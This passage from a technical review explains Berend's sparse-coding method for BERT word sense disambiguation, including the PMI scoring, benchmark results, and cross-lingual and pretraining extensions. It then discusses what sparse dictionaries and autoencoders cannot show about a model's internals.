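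Even these traces show only that one prediction changes before another. Showing that the later pattern depends on the earlier one would require removing the earlier pattern from the hidden states and then running BERT's remaining layers. If subtracting the factors for names and dates at layer 6 weakened the biography factor at layer 10, and subtracting unrelated factors of the same strength did not, BERT would be building the biography factor from the factors for names and dates.

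## How do sparse codes pick the sense of a word in context?

Yun and colleagues gave each factor a meaning by reading its strongest examples. Four months earlier, Berend had linked directions to meanings that lexicographers had listed, and used those links to choose a word's meaning in a sentence. This task, word sense disambiguation (WSD), has recorded correct answers, so researchers can judge the links by how often they lead to the right choice.

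### Synsets and labelled text

Most researchers working on English WSD take their word meanings from WordNet, a lexical database compiled by experts. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share a meaning, together with a short definition. A lemma, the dictionary form of a word, can belong to several synsets. *LMMS Reloaded* (Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados, 2021) gives the example of "mouse", which belongs to one synset for the rodent and another for the computer device. The noun "dog" shares a synset with "domestic dog", and the verb "dog" shares one with "chase". Each pairing of a lemma with a synset is one sense. WordNet 3.0, the version Berend used, has 147,306 lemmas, 117,659 synsets and 206,949 senses.

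According to Penn's *Word sense disambiguation*, 79% of the words in WordNet have only one sense, but 84% of the word occurrences in the British National Corpus are of words with more than one. Dictionaries also divide meanings differently, with ambiguous words averaging 2.96 senses in WordNet and 3.83 in Longman's Dictionary of Contemporary English. The "right" sense in this task is the one an annotator picked from WordNet's list, and a different dictionary would have offered different choices.

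SemCor, Berend's training text, has 226,036 sense labels, which come from WordNet. It is the largest hand-labelled English collection of its kind, but it covers only 16.11% of WordNet's senses, according to *Language Modelling Makes Sense* (Loureiro and Jorge, 2019). That is about 33,300 senses, with an average of about seven labelled tokens each. A few common senses take up a large share of the labels, so many others must have only one or two.

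### The dense-centroid method

Loureiro and Jorge represent each sense by an average. They run SemCor through BERT, collect the hidden states of all the tokens labelled with a given sense, and compute

v = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

where the cs are the n hidden states. To label a new token, they compute its hidden state and choose the sense whose average points in the most similar direction. If "mouse" appears in a sentence about cheese, its hidden state should lie closer to the average for the rodent than to the average for the device.

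Berend modelled a baseline on this method. It averages the hidden states for each synset, without turning them into sparse codes, to give a dense centroid. As printed, the baseline scores a synset by the inner product of its average with the new hidden state, whereas Loureiro and Jorge use the cosine. The two measures can give different results because an average of dissimilar vectors is shorter than an average of similar ones. Unless the averages are rescaled, the inner product puts senses with varied uses at a disadvantage.

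Both methods consider only the senses that WordNet lists for the token's lemma, which makes the task much easier. When Loureiro and Jorge removed the restriction to the correct lemma and part of speech, each token had more than 200,000 candidate senses instead of at most 59, and the F1 score fell from 73.8% to 42.7%. Adding a static vector for the word itself raised it to 64.4%. Much of the loss seems to occur because hidden states don't reliably identify their own word. A good WSD score therefore shows that a method can choose among a few listed senses, but not that it can recognise a meaning from the hidden state alone.

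Words that never appear in SemCor are a problem for any method based on its labels. Earlier systems assigned each such word its most frequent sense. Loureiro and Jorge instead gave each sense without labelled tokens the average of its synonyms' vectors. If there were none, they used the average over senses under the same broader term, and failing that, the average over one of WordNet's 45 general categories, such as animals. Synonyms raise the share of senses with vectors from 16% to 27%, broader terms raise it to 75%, and categories raise it to 100%.

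Berend pools the labels by synset, so synonyms share evidence. A labelled occurrence of "chase", for example, also counts as evidence for the corresponding sense of the verb "dog". The method doesn't otherwise use WordNet's network of relations. A synset with no labelled tokens can't get a positive score from SemCor alone, although Berend later added WordNet's definitions to the training data.

### From coefficients to scores

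Berend replaces the averages with a table that has one row per direction and one column per synset. Each entry is a score for how strongly the direction is associated with the synset. To fill in the table, the method first computes the sparse code of every labelled token, using the dictionary learned earlier. It then takes these steps for each direction b and synset s:

1. Add up the coefficients of b over all tokens labelled s. Call the total C(b, s).
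2. Divide by the sum of all the totals in the table, which gives p(b, s).
3. Compute the pointwise mutual information, PMI(b, s) = log [p(b, s) / (p(b) p(s))], where p(b) is the sum of row b and p(s) the sum of column s.
4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Divide by −log p(b, s).

The result is the normalised positive PMI. The ps add up to 1, as probabilities do, but they are shares of the coefficients, so a token with a coefficient of 0.4 counts twice as much as one with 0.2. Unlabelled tokens add nothing to any total.

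Suppose there are only two directions and two senses of "mouse", the rodent and the device. Direction 1 has totals of 8 for the rodent and 2 for the device, and direction 2 has totals of 1 for the rodent and 9 for the device. The four totals add up to 20.

| Direction | Sense | Total | p(b, s) | p(b) p(s) | PMI | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, rodent | 8 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
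| 1 | 2, device | 2 | 0.10 | 0.275 | −1.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, rodent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.225 | −1.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, device | 9 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

The fifth column is the share that each pair would have if directions and senses were unrelated. Direction 1 has half of all the coefficients, and sense 1 has 9/20 of them, so by chance the pair would have 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. It actually has 0.40, which is 1.78 times as much, and the natural logarithm of 1.78 is 0.58. Dividing by −log 0.40, which is 0.92, gives 0.63. (The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the final score, because it cancels in the division.)

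To label a new token, the method computes its sparse code, multiplies each coefficient by the direction's score for a sense, and adds up the products. For a token with the code (0.3, 0.1), the sums are:

- rodent: 0.3 × 0.63 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.19
- device: 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.06

The method chooses the rodent sense. With real codes, it sums over dozens of active directions and chooses the highest-scoring synset among those WordNet lists for the lemma.

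### The reason for each step

Raw totals would favour common senses. If SemCor had ten times as many labelled rodents, used in the same way, the totals would be 80 for the rodent and 2 for the device in direction 1, and 10 and 9 in direction 2. A token with the code (0.1, 0.3) mostly uses direction 2, which is associated with the device. But multiplying its code by the raw totals gives 11 for the rodent and 2.9 for the device, so the rodent scores higher only because it has more examples. PMI removes this advantage by dividing by p(s). The final scores become 0.39 for direction 1 with the rodent and 0.61 for direction 2 with the device, so the token scores 0.04 for the rodent and 0.18 for the device, which is the correct sense.

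Dividing by p(b) does the same for directions. A direction that is active on nearly every token has large totals with every frequent sense, but its share of any one sense is about the same as its share overall. Its PMI is therefore close to zero, and it hardly affects the choice of sense.

Setting negative values to zero means that a direction can count in favour of a sense but never against it. Berend cites earlier studies of word co-occurrence that found negative PMI values harmful. Most of the totals are also zero, and without this step their logarithms would be minus infinity. A sense with seven labelled tokens and 50 active directions per token can involve at most 350 of the 3,000 directions. The rest may be missing only because seven tokens are a small sample, so their absence is weak evidence against the sense.

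The last step corrects a bias towards rare senses, which probably arises because they have so few examples. Suppose a sense has a single labelled token with 30 equally active directions. Each direction then has 1/30 of that sense's coefficients. If each also has only 1/3,000 of the coefficients overall, the ratio p(x|y)/p(x) is 100, and the PMI, which is its logarithm, is 4.6. All 30 directions get this PMI, including those that were active only because of the topic of that one sentence. A frequent sense appears in many sentences, so the incidental directions differ from token to token and each ends up with a small share. Berend says that the bias arises because p(x|y) is close to p(x) for a rare event x, but this can't be the reason, since the PMI would then be close to zero.

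Dividing by −log p(b, s) lowers the scores of rare pairs more than those of common ones. If every labelled token has the same coefficient total, the rare pair above has a joint probability of about 1 in 6.8 million. The negative logarithm is 15.7, which reduces the score from 4.6 to 0.29. For a sense with 1,000 labelled tokens and a direction that has 2% of that sense's coefficients but only 0.1% of the coefficients overall, the PMI is 3.0 and the negative logarithm is 9.3, so the score is 0.32. When both directions are equally active on a token, the division therefore changes the chosen sense from the rare one to the common one.

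The division also gives the scores a fixed maximum of 1. If a direction is active only on tokens with one sense, and no other direction is active on tokens with that sense, then p(b), p(s) and p(b, s) are all equal. The PMI is then −log p(b, s), so the normalised score is 1 however common the sense is.

However, normalisation may be a weak correction. In Role and Nadif's *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*, it left the ranking of about 71,000 word pairs from French Wikipedia categories largely unchanged. In one example, the rarer pair "basidiomycota" and "champignon" had a PMI of 13.7, against 10.6 for the more common "chanson" and "single". Normalisation nearly closed the gap, but the rarer pair still scored higher, at 0.92 against 0.91. WSD compares only the senses of one lemma, where closing such a gap can be enough to change which sense is chosen.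 The benefit still seems to vary. Berend (2023), in *Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD*, made normalisation optional and found little overall difference across 17 languages, although it had clearly helped in the original English experiments.

### Which parts need labels?

Berend learned the dictionary from hidden states alone, without sense labels. Berend used the labels only to add up the coefficients by synset. They determine which senses each direction is linked to but don't change the directions.

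This separation lets the same dictionary work with other kinds of label. Berend also used it for part-of-speech tagging, with new labelled text from four collections. The method was otherwise unchanged, except that 17 parts of speech replaced the synsets as the table's columns. A direction could then have one set of scores for senses and another for parts of speech. The later work on other languages reused both the English dictionary and the English sense scores. For each language, Berend learned a linear map from translated word pairs, used it to align the hidden states with those of the English model, and then coded and scored them as if they were English. The scores used no sense labels from those languages, although labelled development data guided choices such as which layers to use.

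Berend's directions come from recurring patterns in BERT's hidden states. If they line up with WordNet's senses, the sense labels didn't impose that alignment, even though people had to supply the labels to find it. A classifier trained on sense labels would learn directions that separate the listed senses by design, so those directions would be poor evidence about how BERT arranges its hidden states.

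### Reading a direction from its scores

Each row of the table describes one direction. In the "mouse" example, direction 1 scores 0.63 for the rodent and zero for the device, so a reader could call it a rodent direction without looking at any sentences. In a real table, a row may have positive scores for many synsets. A direction linked to "loan", "deposit" and the financial sense of "bank" would suggest finance. One linked equally to every sense of "bank" would suggest the word itself, and it would do little to separate those senses because it would add about the same amount to each.

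This avoids several weaknesses of naming a factor from its top examples. The annotators labelled SemCor long before BERT existed, so nobody could adjust the labels to suit a direction. The totals include weak activations as well as strong ones, although strong ones count for more. PMI also compares each association with chance. The percentages that Yun and colleagues report for labels such as "something unfortunate happened" lack this comparison.

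Sense labels could also resolve some doubts about Yun and colleagues' factors. The Brown corpus couldn't show whether their factor for the verb "left" separates departing from bequeathing, but WordNet has a different synset for each. Someone could run SemCor through the smaller BERT model, compute the factor's coefficients on every labelled form of "leave", and see whether they are higher for one synset. Berend used the table only to choose labels for tokens and did not publish this kind of analysis for individual directions.

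A person still has to interpret the rows, and the vocabulary is limited to what WordNet lists. WordNet covers nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so it has no entry for a repeated phrase, a unit conversion or the opening of a biography. If one of Berend's directions responded to repetition, its row would show only the senses of words repeated in SemCor, and those scores could be positive but misleading. A person who read the passages might notice the repetition, as Yun and colleagues did for factor 297.

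Unlabelled tokens can also make a row misleading. A direction could be active mainly on commas and only occasionally on a few nouns. Because commas have no sense labels, the totals exclude them, and the row would describe the direction only by the nouns. One could detect such cases by calculating what fraction of each direction's coefficients falls on labelled tokens, and treat rows with a small fraction with caution.

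The table also cannot show distinctions finer than WordNet's. If BERT has one direction for mice in laboratories and another for mice in kitchens, both will score high for the same rodent synset and look like duplicates. A reader would have to compare the sentences that activate each direction to see how they differ.

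## How well did sparse sense codes perform, and where did the gain come from?

In 2020, Berend's method reached an F-score of 78.8 on the standard English benchmark for word senses, five points above a system that averages BERT's hidden states. When both systems used the same labelled text, Berend's was 1.9 points ahead. The other 3.1 points came from extra training data.

### Scores on the English benchmark

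The benchmark combines five test sets from the Senseval and SemEval competitions and has 7,253 labelled words. If a system answers every case, its F-score is the percentage it gets right, so one point is about 73 words. A baseline that always chooses a word's most frequent sense scores 65.2.

In the table below, LMMS is Loureiro and Jorge's averaging method, and the number after the name is the length of its sense vectors. GlossBERT is a version of BERT trained further to judge whether a WordNet definition, or gloss, fits a word in a sentence. EWISER is a trained classifier that also uses WordNet's network of relations.

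| System | Training material | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent sense | SemCor | 65.2 |
| LMMS-1024 | SemCor, WordNet relations | 73.8 |
| LMMS-2348 | SemCor, relations, glosses, static word vectors | 75.4 |
| Berend | SemCor | 75.7 |
| Berend | SemCor, glosses | 76.8 |
| GlossBERT | SemCor, glosses | 77.0 |
| EWISER | SemCor, glosses, relations | 78.3 |
| Berend | SemCor, glosses, annotated gloss corpus | 78.8 |
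| EWISER | SemCor, glosses, relations, further labelled text | 80.1 |

Berend claims in the abstract that the method gets better results than more complex systems built for the task, but with SemCor and glosses it scored 0.2 points below GlossBERT, a difference of about 15 words. It outscored GlossBERT only with the Princeton WordNet Gloss Corpus, which adds sense labels to the words in WordNet's definitions. That corpus has 614,435 labels, nearly three times as many as SemCor. The extra labels raised the score on the SemEval-2007 words from 68.8 to 73.0 but lowered it on Senseval-3 from 77.8 to 77.3.

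Berend discusses EWISER, which came out earlier in 2020, but leaves it out of the table of results. Its scores here come from Loureiro and colleagues. Berend's table is meant for methods that use SemCor and optionally glosses, so EWISER's use of relations could be the reason. But LMMS uses relations too, and it is in the table. With EWISER included, Berend's method would not have had the best score. (The totals for GlossBERT and EWISER each include one test set that their makers used for development, which probably flatters them a little.)

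Berend's result looks better among methods that leave BERT unchanged and compare hidden states with stored sense vectors. ARES, which relied on many automatically produced labels, has the highest score for such a method in Loureiro and colleagues' table, at 77.9.

### The gain with equal data

Berend's system scored 75.7, which is 1.9 points above LMMS-1024's 73.8. Both systems use BERT-large and the SemCor labels, but only LMMS uses WordNet's relations, so if anything the comparison favours LMMS. Loureiro and colleagues report 73.5 for plain averages of BERT-large's hidden states without the relations, 2.2 points below Berend's score.

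*SzegedAI at SemEval-2021 Task 2* (Berend, 2021) made a cleaner comparison a year later. It gave the dense and sparse methods the same training data, including the gloss corpus, and scored both on the same 7,253 words. It also tested XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer trained on text in many languages.

| Layers used | BERT, dense | BERT, sparse | Gain | XLM-RoBERTa, dense | XLM-RoBERTa, sparse | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
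| 21 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 3.2 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 5.5 |
| 22 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 69.2 | 75.3 | 6.1 |
| 23 | 76.0 | 78.6 | 2.6 | 67.9 | 74.9 | 7.0 |
| 24 | 74.5 | 78.0 | 3.5 | 64.8 | 72.8 | 8.0 |
| 21 to 24 | 75.7 | 78.8 | 3.1 | 69.2 | 75.4 | 6.2 |

For BERT, the gain is between two and four points at every layer tested. The dense method, which uses averages, scores 75.7 when trained on all the data, more than 800,000 labels. Berend's sparse method gets the same score with only SemCor's 226,036 labels.

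That gain is also larger than the gain from switching to a better network. Loureiro and colleagues tested the averaging method on 14 transformers, using SemCor's labels and WordNet's relations. The best, a very large model called ALBERT-XXL, scored 75.1, below Berend's 75.7 with BERT.

The gain was roughly twice as large for XLM-RoBERTa as for BERT, and for both networks it was largest at layer 24, where the averages did worst. This suggests that the method partly corrects for something that makes hidden states hard to compare directly, and that this problem is worse in XLM-RoBERTa.

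### Is sparsity the cause?

Berend's method combines sparse codes with normalised positive PMI, and the averages use neither. To separate the two, Berend compared six variants at every layer, with all the training data:

- dense centroids, the plain averages of hidden states
- sparse centroids, which average the sparse codes and don't use PMI
- plain PMI
- PMI with negative values set to zero
- normalised PMI
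- normalised PMI with negative values set to zero, the full method

Sparse centroids did clearly worse than the PMI variants, so sparsity alone doesn't produce the gain. Normalisation helped most, with normalised PMI scoring at least 4 points above plain PMI at every layer. Setting negative values to zero helped less, and its benefit seemed to add to that of normalisation.

Those 4 points are more than the sparse code's whole advantage over dense centroids. At layer 21, the full method scores 79.0 and the dense centroids score 75.8. If a sparse code with plain PMI is at least 4 points below the full method, it scores at most 75.0. The same subtraction puts it slightly below the dense centroids at layers 22, 23 and 24, assuming that setting negatives to zero did no harm at those layers.

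PMI without sparsity did no better. When Berend adapted the PMI scores to dense hidden states, the results "dropped severely". Berend doesn't say why, but a likely cause is that PMI separates senses less sharply when every coordinate is active on every token. For example, a sparse direction might be active on 2% of all tokens and 60% of those with a given sense. If its coefficients are of similar size whenever it is active, its association with the sense is about 30 times what would be expected by chance, and the PMI is 3.4. A dense coordinate is nonzero on every token. If its average size is 0.50 overall and 0.55 for the sense, the ratio is only 1.1 and the PMI is 0.1. Dense coordinates also take negative values, which have no natural meaning as shares of a total.

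The gain comes from using sparse codes and PMI together. PMI needs coefficients that are usually zero, and sparse codes help only when the scoring rule uses which directions are active. This finding is narrower than the title of Berend's paper, "Sparsity Makes Sense", suggests, but sparse codes are still necessary for the gain.

Sense frequency may account for some of the gain. Normalisation shifts the sparse scores towards common senses, which are more often right, whereas the dense centroids don't use frequency. A simple control would be to add a small bonus for frequent senses to the dense scores. If that recovered two of the three points, much less of the gain could be attributed to the sparse codes.

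Another possible cause of the gain is that all of BERT's hidden states resemble one another. *Masked Latent Semantic Modeling* (Berend, 2023) illustrates this with the words "cake", "soup", "cat" and "fox", each in a short sentence. The dense hidden states have pairwise cosine similarities between 0.72 and 0.82. The sparse codes have similarities of 0.46 for "cake" and "soup", 0.58 for "cat" and "fox", and below 0.09 for every pair of a food and an animal, so they have removed most of what the four words share. However, the example uses only four hand-picked sentences. Subtracting the average hidden state from each dense vector might also achieve much the same thing, but neither the 2020 nor the 2021 comparison includes that baseline.

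Dictionaries of 1,500, 2,000 and 3,000 directions gave similar scores, so Berend didn't need to tune the size to get the result. All three beat the dense centroids by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance (p well below 0.01). But even the smallest dictionary has more directions than the 1,024 dimensions of a hidden state, so we can't tell from this test whether an overcomplete dictionary is necessary. Berend also didn't vary the sparsity penalty or try a dictionary of random directions. If random directions worked nearly as well, little of the gain would come from fitting the dictionary to BERT's activations.

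### Parts of speech

For part-of-speech tagging, Berend used development data to choose each method's layer for each of the four labelled collections. The accuracies on the test data were:

| Collection | Dense centroids | Sparse codes with PMI | Gain | Layer, dense | Layer, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWT | 86.66% | 91.81% | 5.15 | 13 | 13 |
| GUM | 89.58% | 92.93% | 3.35 | 13 | 13 |
| LinES | 91.24% | 94.64% | 3.40 | 13 | 14 |
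| ParTUT | 90.73% | 92.99% | 2.26 | 6 | 11 |

The sparse method makes 39% fewer errors on EWT and 24% fewer on ParTUT. Since nobody adjusted the dictionary for this task, the result is good evidence that the directions carry grammatical information as well as senses.

It is less clear how good the tagging is in absolute terms. Berend compares it only with the dense centroids and reports no scores for dedicated taggers. The centroids may be a weak baseline here, because their inner product, as printed, puts varied categories at a disadvantage, and nouns and verbs are much broader than a single word sense. The published LMMS scores provide an independent check on the baseline for senses, but there is nothing similar for parts of speech.

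The best layers for parts of speech are near the middle of BERT's 24, while the last four all work well for senses. This fits probing studies, which found that grammar comes before meaning on average, though the sense result depends partly on the task. Using the dense method, Loureiro and colleagues found that the second-to-last layer was best for choosing among a word's listed senses in five of six BERT models. The eleventh layer was best when they withheld the list and made the same BERT-large model choose among all of WordNet's senses. The list already identifies the word, so a late layer that has lost some information about the word's identity can still do well when the list is provided.

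### From English to other languages

The 2021 system competed in a task called word-in-context, in which systems had to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Some pairs were in the same language, and others combined an English sentence with one in Arabic, French, Russian or Chinese.

Berend's system used no labelled pairs. It encoded each sentence with XLM-RoBERTa, ranked all of WordNet's synsets for the target word, and kept the top 100 for each sentence. It then measured how much the two lists overlapped. To decide how much overlap counts as the same meaning, it fitted two bell curves to the overlap scores of the whole test set, one for pairs with the same meaning and one for the rest.

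On the simplest measure of overlap, the number of shared synsets divided by the number in either list, sparse codes averaged 65.2 across the five languages and dense vectors averaged 59.9. For cross-language pairs, the averages were 65.5 for sparse codes and 62.3 for dense vectors. But dense vectors did slightly better in English, 70.6 to 70.4, on a measure based on where each list's top synset ranks in the other.

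Berend acknowledges that the system was well behind the best entries. For a rough comparison, *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021) reports 78.5% on the English development pairs for ESCHER, a trained system that labels both words with senses and checks whether the labels match. ESCHER chose from WordNet's list of senses for each word, a restriction Berend had dropped so that Berend's system would work in languages without such a list.

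Berend's larger study of 17 languages, from Basque to Chinese, compared one multilingual model with separate models for each language. Berend reports these average F-scores:

| | Dense | Sparse | Gain from sparse codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multilingual model | 61.98 | 66.04 | 4.06 |
| Separate models, aligned with English BERT | 66.96 | 68.47 | 1.51 |
| Gain from separate models | 4.98 | 2.43 | |

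The total improvement is 6.5 points, from 62.0 to 68.5. Berend attributes 5 of them to the separate models and 1.5 to sparsity, which is correct if the change of models is counted first. If sparsity is counted first, it accounts for 4.1 points and the separate models for 2.4. Neither order is more correct. The effects overlap, probably because both changes compensate for the multilingual model's weak hidden states.

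Part of the 1.5-point gain comes from tuning, because Berend used development data to choose, for each language, whether to normalise the PMI scores, and dense vectors have no such setting. The sparse average is 67.69 with normalisation always on and 67.96 with it always off, which reduces the gain with the separate models to 0.7 or 1.0 points. With the multilingual model, a fixed setting barely changes the gain, which stays at 3.7 points or more.

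In the English experiment, the sparse method seemed to beat the dense vectors only with normalisation. Across the 17 languages, it beat them even without normalisation. It isn't settled how much of the gain generally depends on normalisation, because the two experiments differ in several ways, including the training data, and the unnormalised variant in the cross-lingual study still set negative values to zero.

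With separate models, the sparse codes did better in 16 of the 17 languages. The largest gain was 4.2 points, in Catalan, and the one loss was 0.06 points, in Danish. The sparse codes also compared well with other systems. The best earlier result on this benchmark was 65.66, from a classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa. EWISER, which had been ahead of Berend in English, averaged 62.16.

### Predicting sparse codes in place of masked words

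In 2023, Berend used sparse codes to train a new model rather than to analyse a finished one. BERT's fill-in-the-blank task treats the original word as the only right answer. If the text reads "Alice is eating a" and the hidden word is "cake", the training penalises "pear" and "soup" as if they made no sense. Berend instead trained a model to predict the hidden word's sparse code, which "cake" and "soup" partly share.

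The codes come from an existing BERT model, the teacher. The teacher processes the unmasked sentence, and sparse coding turns its final hidden state for a given word into coefficients for 3,000 directions. These are divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. A new model, the student, receives the same sentence with that word masked and learns to output the normalized coefficients. The student had 8 layers and 42 million parameters, and trained for 300,000 steps on Wikipedia.

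Berend then trained each student further on ten language tasks, ten times per task, and averaged the scores:

| What the student predicts | Average score |
|---|---|
| The masked word | 0.7675 |
| The teacher's probabilities for the masked word (distillation) | 0.7709 |
| The word's sparse code | 0.7815 |
| WordNet's general category for the word | 0.6596 |

The fairest comparison is with distillation, because that student also learns from a teacher, and sparse codes gained about one point over it. They also sped up training. After a quarter of the steps, the student that predicted sparse codes already scored higher than the others did at the end. Its final average nearly equalled the 0.7818 of a 110-million-parameter model trained on masked words.

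When the student had to predict only the strongest direction for each word instead of the full code, the average fell to 0.762, below that of ordinary masked-word training. A single direction is therefore a poor summary of a word in context, which is a reason to be cautious about explaining a token by its most active factor.

The student probably did not improve by getting better at word senses. On the word-in-context task, the closest of the ten to sense disambiguation, distillation scored slightly higher than sparse codes (0.644 against 0.639). The benefit also depended on the teacher, disappearing with BERT-large (0.7696 for sparse codes and 0.7698 for distillation) but exceeding two points with RoBERTa-large. Berend tested only English and one size of student, and the method needs an already trained model to supply the codes.

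### Word sense disambiguation in 2025 and 2026

Sparse codes no longer compete on accuracy. For years, specialised systems had scored between about 79 and 83 on English benchmarks. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 comparison in which GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, reached the top of that range. It scored 83.2 on a corrected version of the benchmark, against 83.0 for ConSeC, a leading specialised system. On a sample of 400 cases, however, GPT-4o scored 82.5 and a human expert scored 91.25.

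Philippov and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 and found that the best had converged near 95%, with a top score of 95.6%. Each model is given WordNet's senses for a word and chooses one, much as Berend's method does. But the 95.6% isn't directly comparable with Berend's 78.8, because the newer test leaves out words with only one possible sense, which every system gets right, and corrects many errors in the original answers.

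For the latest corrections, three professional lexicographers reviewed 363 of 4,917 cases, selected because language models' answers differed from the existing labels. The lexicographers changed 211 labels and removed 56 cases on which they couldn't agree or found no suitable answer. As Philippov and colleagues acknowledge, every correction therefore moved a label towards a reading that at least one leading model had chosen, which may raise such models' scores.

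Glite LENS, a specialised model with 298 million parameters, scored 83.6 on Berend's original 7,253 cases. That is 4.8 points higher than Berend's best result, or about 350 more words labelled correctly. (Philippov and most of their colleagues work for the company that released the model.) It scored 87.4 on the earlier corrected benchmark and 90.5 on the newest one, so the choice of cases and labels alone can shift a score by about seven points. Glite LENS costs only about $0.13 per million words labelled, so cost is not a reason to prefer sparse codes either.

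It was trained on a version of SemCor that leading language models had relabelled. Retraining three older systems on relabelled text, with no other changes, improved them by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. Berend's method depends on the same SemCor labels, so some of its errors probably come from those labels rather than the codes. Since the dictionary doesn't use labels, testing this would only require recomputing the table of scores that links directions to synsets.

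Some of the remaining errors may be on cases that have no right answer. The three lexicographers agreed only moderately on the hardest cases, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.537, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Merging WordNet's finest distinctions raised both the lexicographers' agreement and the models' accuracy.

Researchers still use sparse dictionaries to study how models represent ambiguous words. Minegishi and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on such words and also used them to examine the language model's internals. They found that the model's deeper layers and its attention component help separate a word's meanings.

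## What could these methods not show about the model itself?

Berend's scores show that sparse codes of BERT's hidden states carry information about word senses, and some of the factors in Yun and colleagues' paper follow recognisable patterns. These results don't show how much of each hidden state the sparse codes capture, whether the directions they use come from BERT's training, whether a second run of sparse coding would find the same directions, or whether BERT uses them to predict words. Since 2023, researchers have tested all four questions on other language models, mostly with sparse autoencoders.

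### What a gallery of examples leaves out

Yun and colleagues do not report what share of their factors they could interpret, how many factors are active on a typical token, or how accurately the codes rebuild the hidden states. A gallery of examples can't replace these figures, because the people who assemble it choose which factors to include. If only one factor in twenty were interpretable, a dictionary of 532 would still contain enough to supply the 26 that they name.

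A random sample would avoid the problem. If someone drew 100 factors blindly and could name 70 of them, the share for the whole dictionary would probably be between 60% and 80%. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they printed the first five directions of a dictionary whose order is arbitrary. Each score is again the correlation between predicted and actual activations:

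| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| the number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The second description is useless for predicting activations, and the last is little better. A gallery from the same dictionary could have shown only directions like the third and fourth.

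The more factors a token activates, the less the name of any one factor explains. If the codes of Yun and colleagues are about as sparse as Berend's, a token that activates the factor for the verb "left" also activates dozens of others. A zero can also mislead, because a factor may be inactive on a word that fits its name. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes dictionaries that contain both a direction for words starting with L and a direction for "lion". The specific direction may prevent the general one from activating on "lion".

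Reconstruction accuracy matters because BERT may use whatever the code omits. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect of such omissions in Pythia-70M, a small GPT-style model, by replacing its hidden states at layer 2 with reconstructions and running the remaining layers. Perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 1 in 25 to 1 in 40.

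The same test would work on BERT. Someone could mask a word, replace the hidden states at layer 6 with the weighted sums Φα, and measure how much the probability of the correct word falls. Repeating this with only the named factors would show how much of BERT's performance those factors account for.

Even an accurate reconstruction would not prove that the dictionary contains the patterns that produced the vectors. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active in each vector. They gave four types of sparse autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four reproduced about 71% of the variance. The best type recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three 7% to 9%, nearly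 all of them the most common ones.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had better results in an easier setting, with 512 directions in 256 dimensions and about five active at a time. They used the same kind of penalty as the BERT studies, and recovery was almost perfect, but only for a limited range of penalty strengths. Berend's codes look more like this easier case, since they have at most about 50 active directions for 1,024 dimensions. But the number of active directions in a code needn't match the number of patterns in the hidden state. Because the range was limited, it would also help to have a justification for the λ of 0.27 that Yun and colleagues chose.

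### Readable directions in untrained networks

Some readable directions would probably appear even in an untrained BERT, because it still gives every occurrence of "park" the same randomly initialized token vector. A dictionary can learn that recurring vector as one of its elements, and the examples that activate the element most strongly will all contain "park".

Heap and colleagues tested how far this goes. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

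- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights that match the mean and variance of the trained ones
- the same random model, but with the trained token vectors restored
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with new random noise in place of the token vector each time a token occurs

Researchers drew 100 directions at random from each autoencoder. A language model described each direction using the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict whether marked tokens in other passages activated it. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for these predictions overlapped between the trained and untrained versions. Only the version with noise in place of token vectors scored close to chance.

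Linear algebra gives a reason to expect some of this. If an input vector is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change from D to WD, but the sparse code z stays the same. The argument isn't exact for a real layer, which also contains nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments random networks kept the sparse structure of their inputs or even strengthened it. BERT's inputs have this structure by design, because each is the sum of just three vectors.

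However, the untrained models had simpler directions. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activation was spread over different tokens. In the untrained models, most directions responded to one token or a few, such as "small" or "tasks", even in late layers. In the trained models, the spread increased with depth, and some directions responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

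The overlap in scores was also smaller in the smaller models, where random versions scored relatively low. BERT's base version, with about 110 million parameters, is near that end of the range. According to Heap and colleagues, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that description scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues also found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that chess may be a poor guide to language, because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare the way a particular word is.

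An early version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The later version makes the narrower claim that average description scores often fail to distinguish trained models from random ones, and says that autoencoders may still find learned features in trained models.

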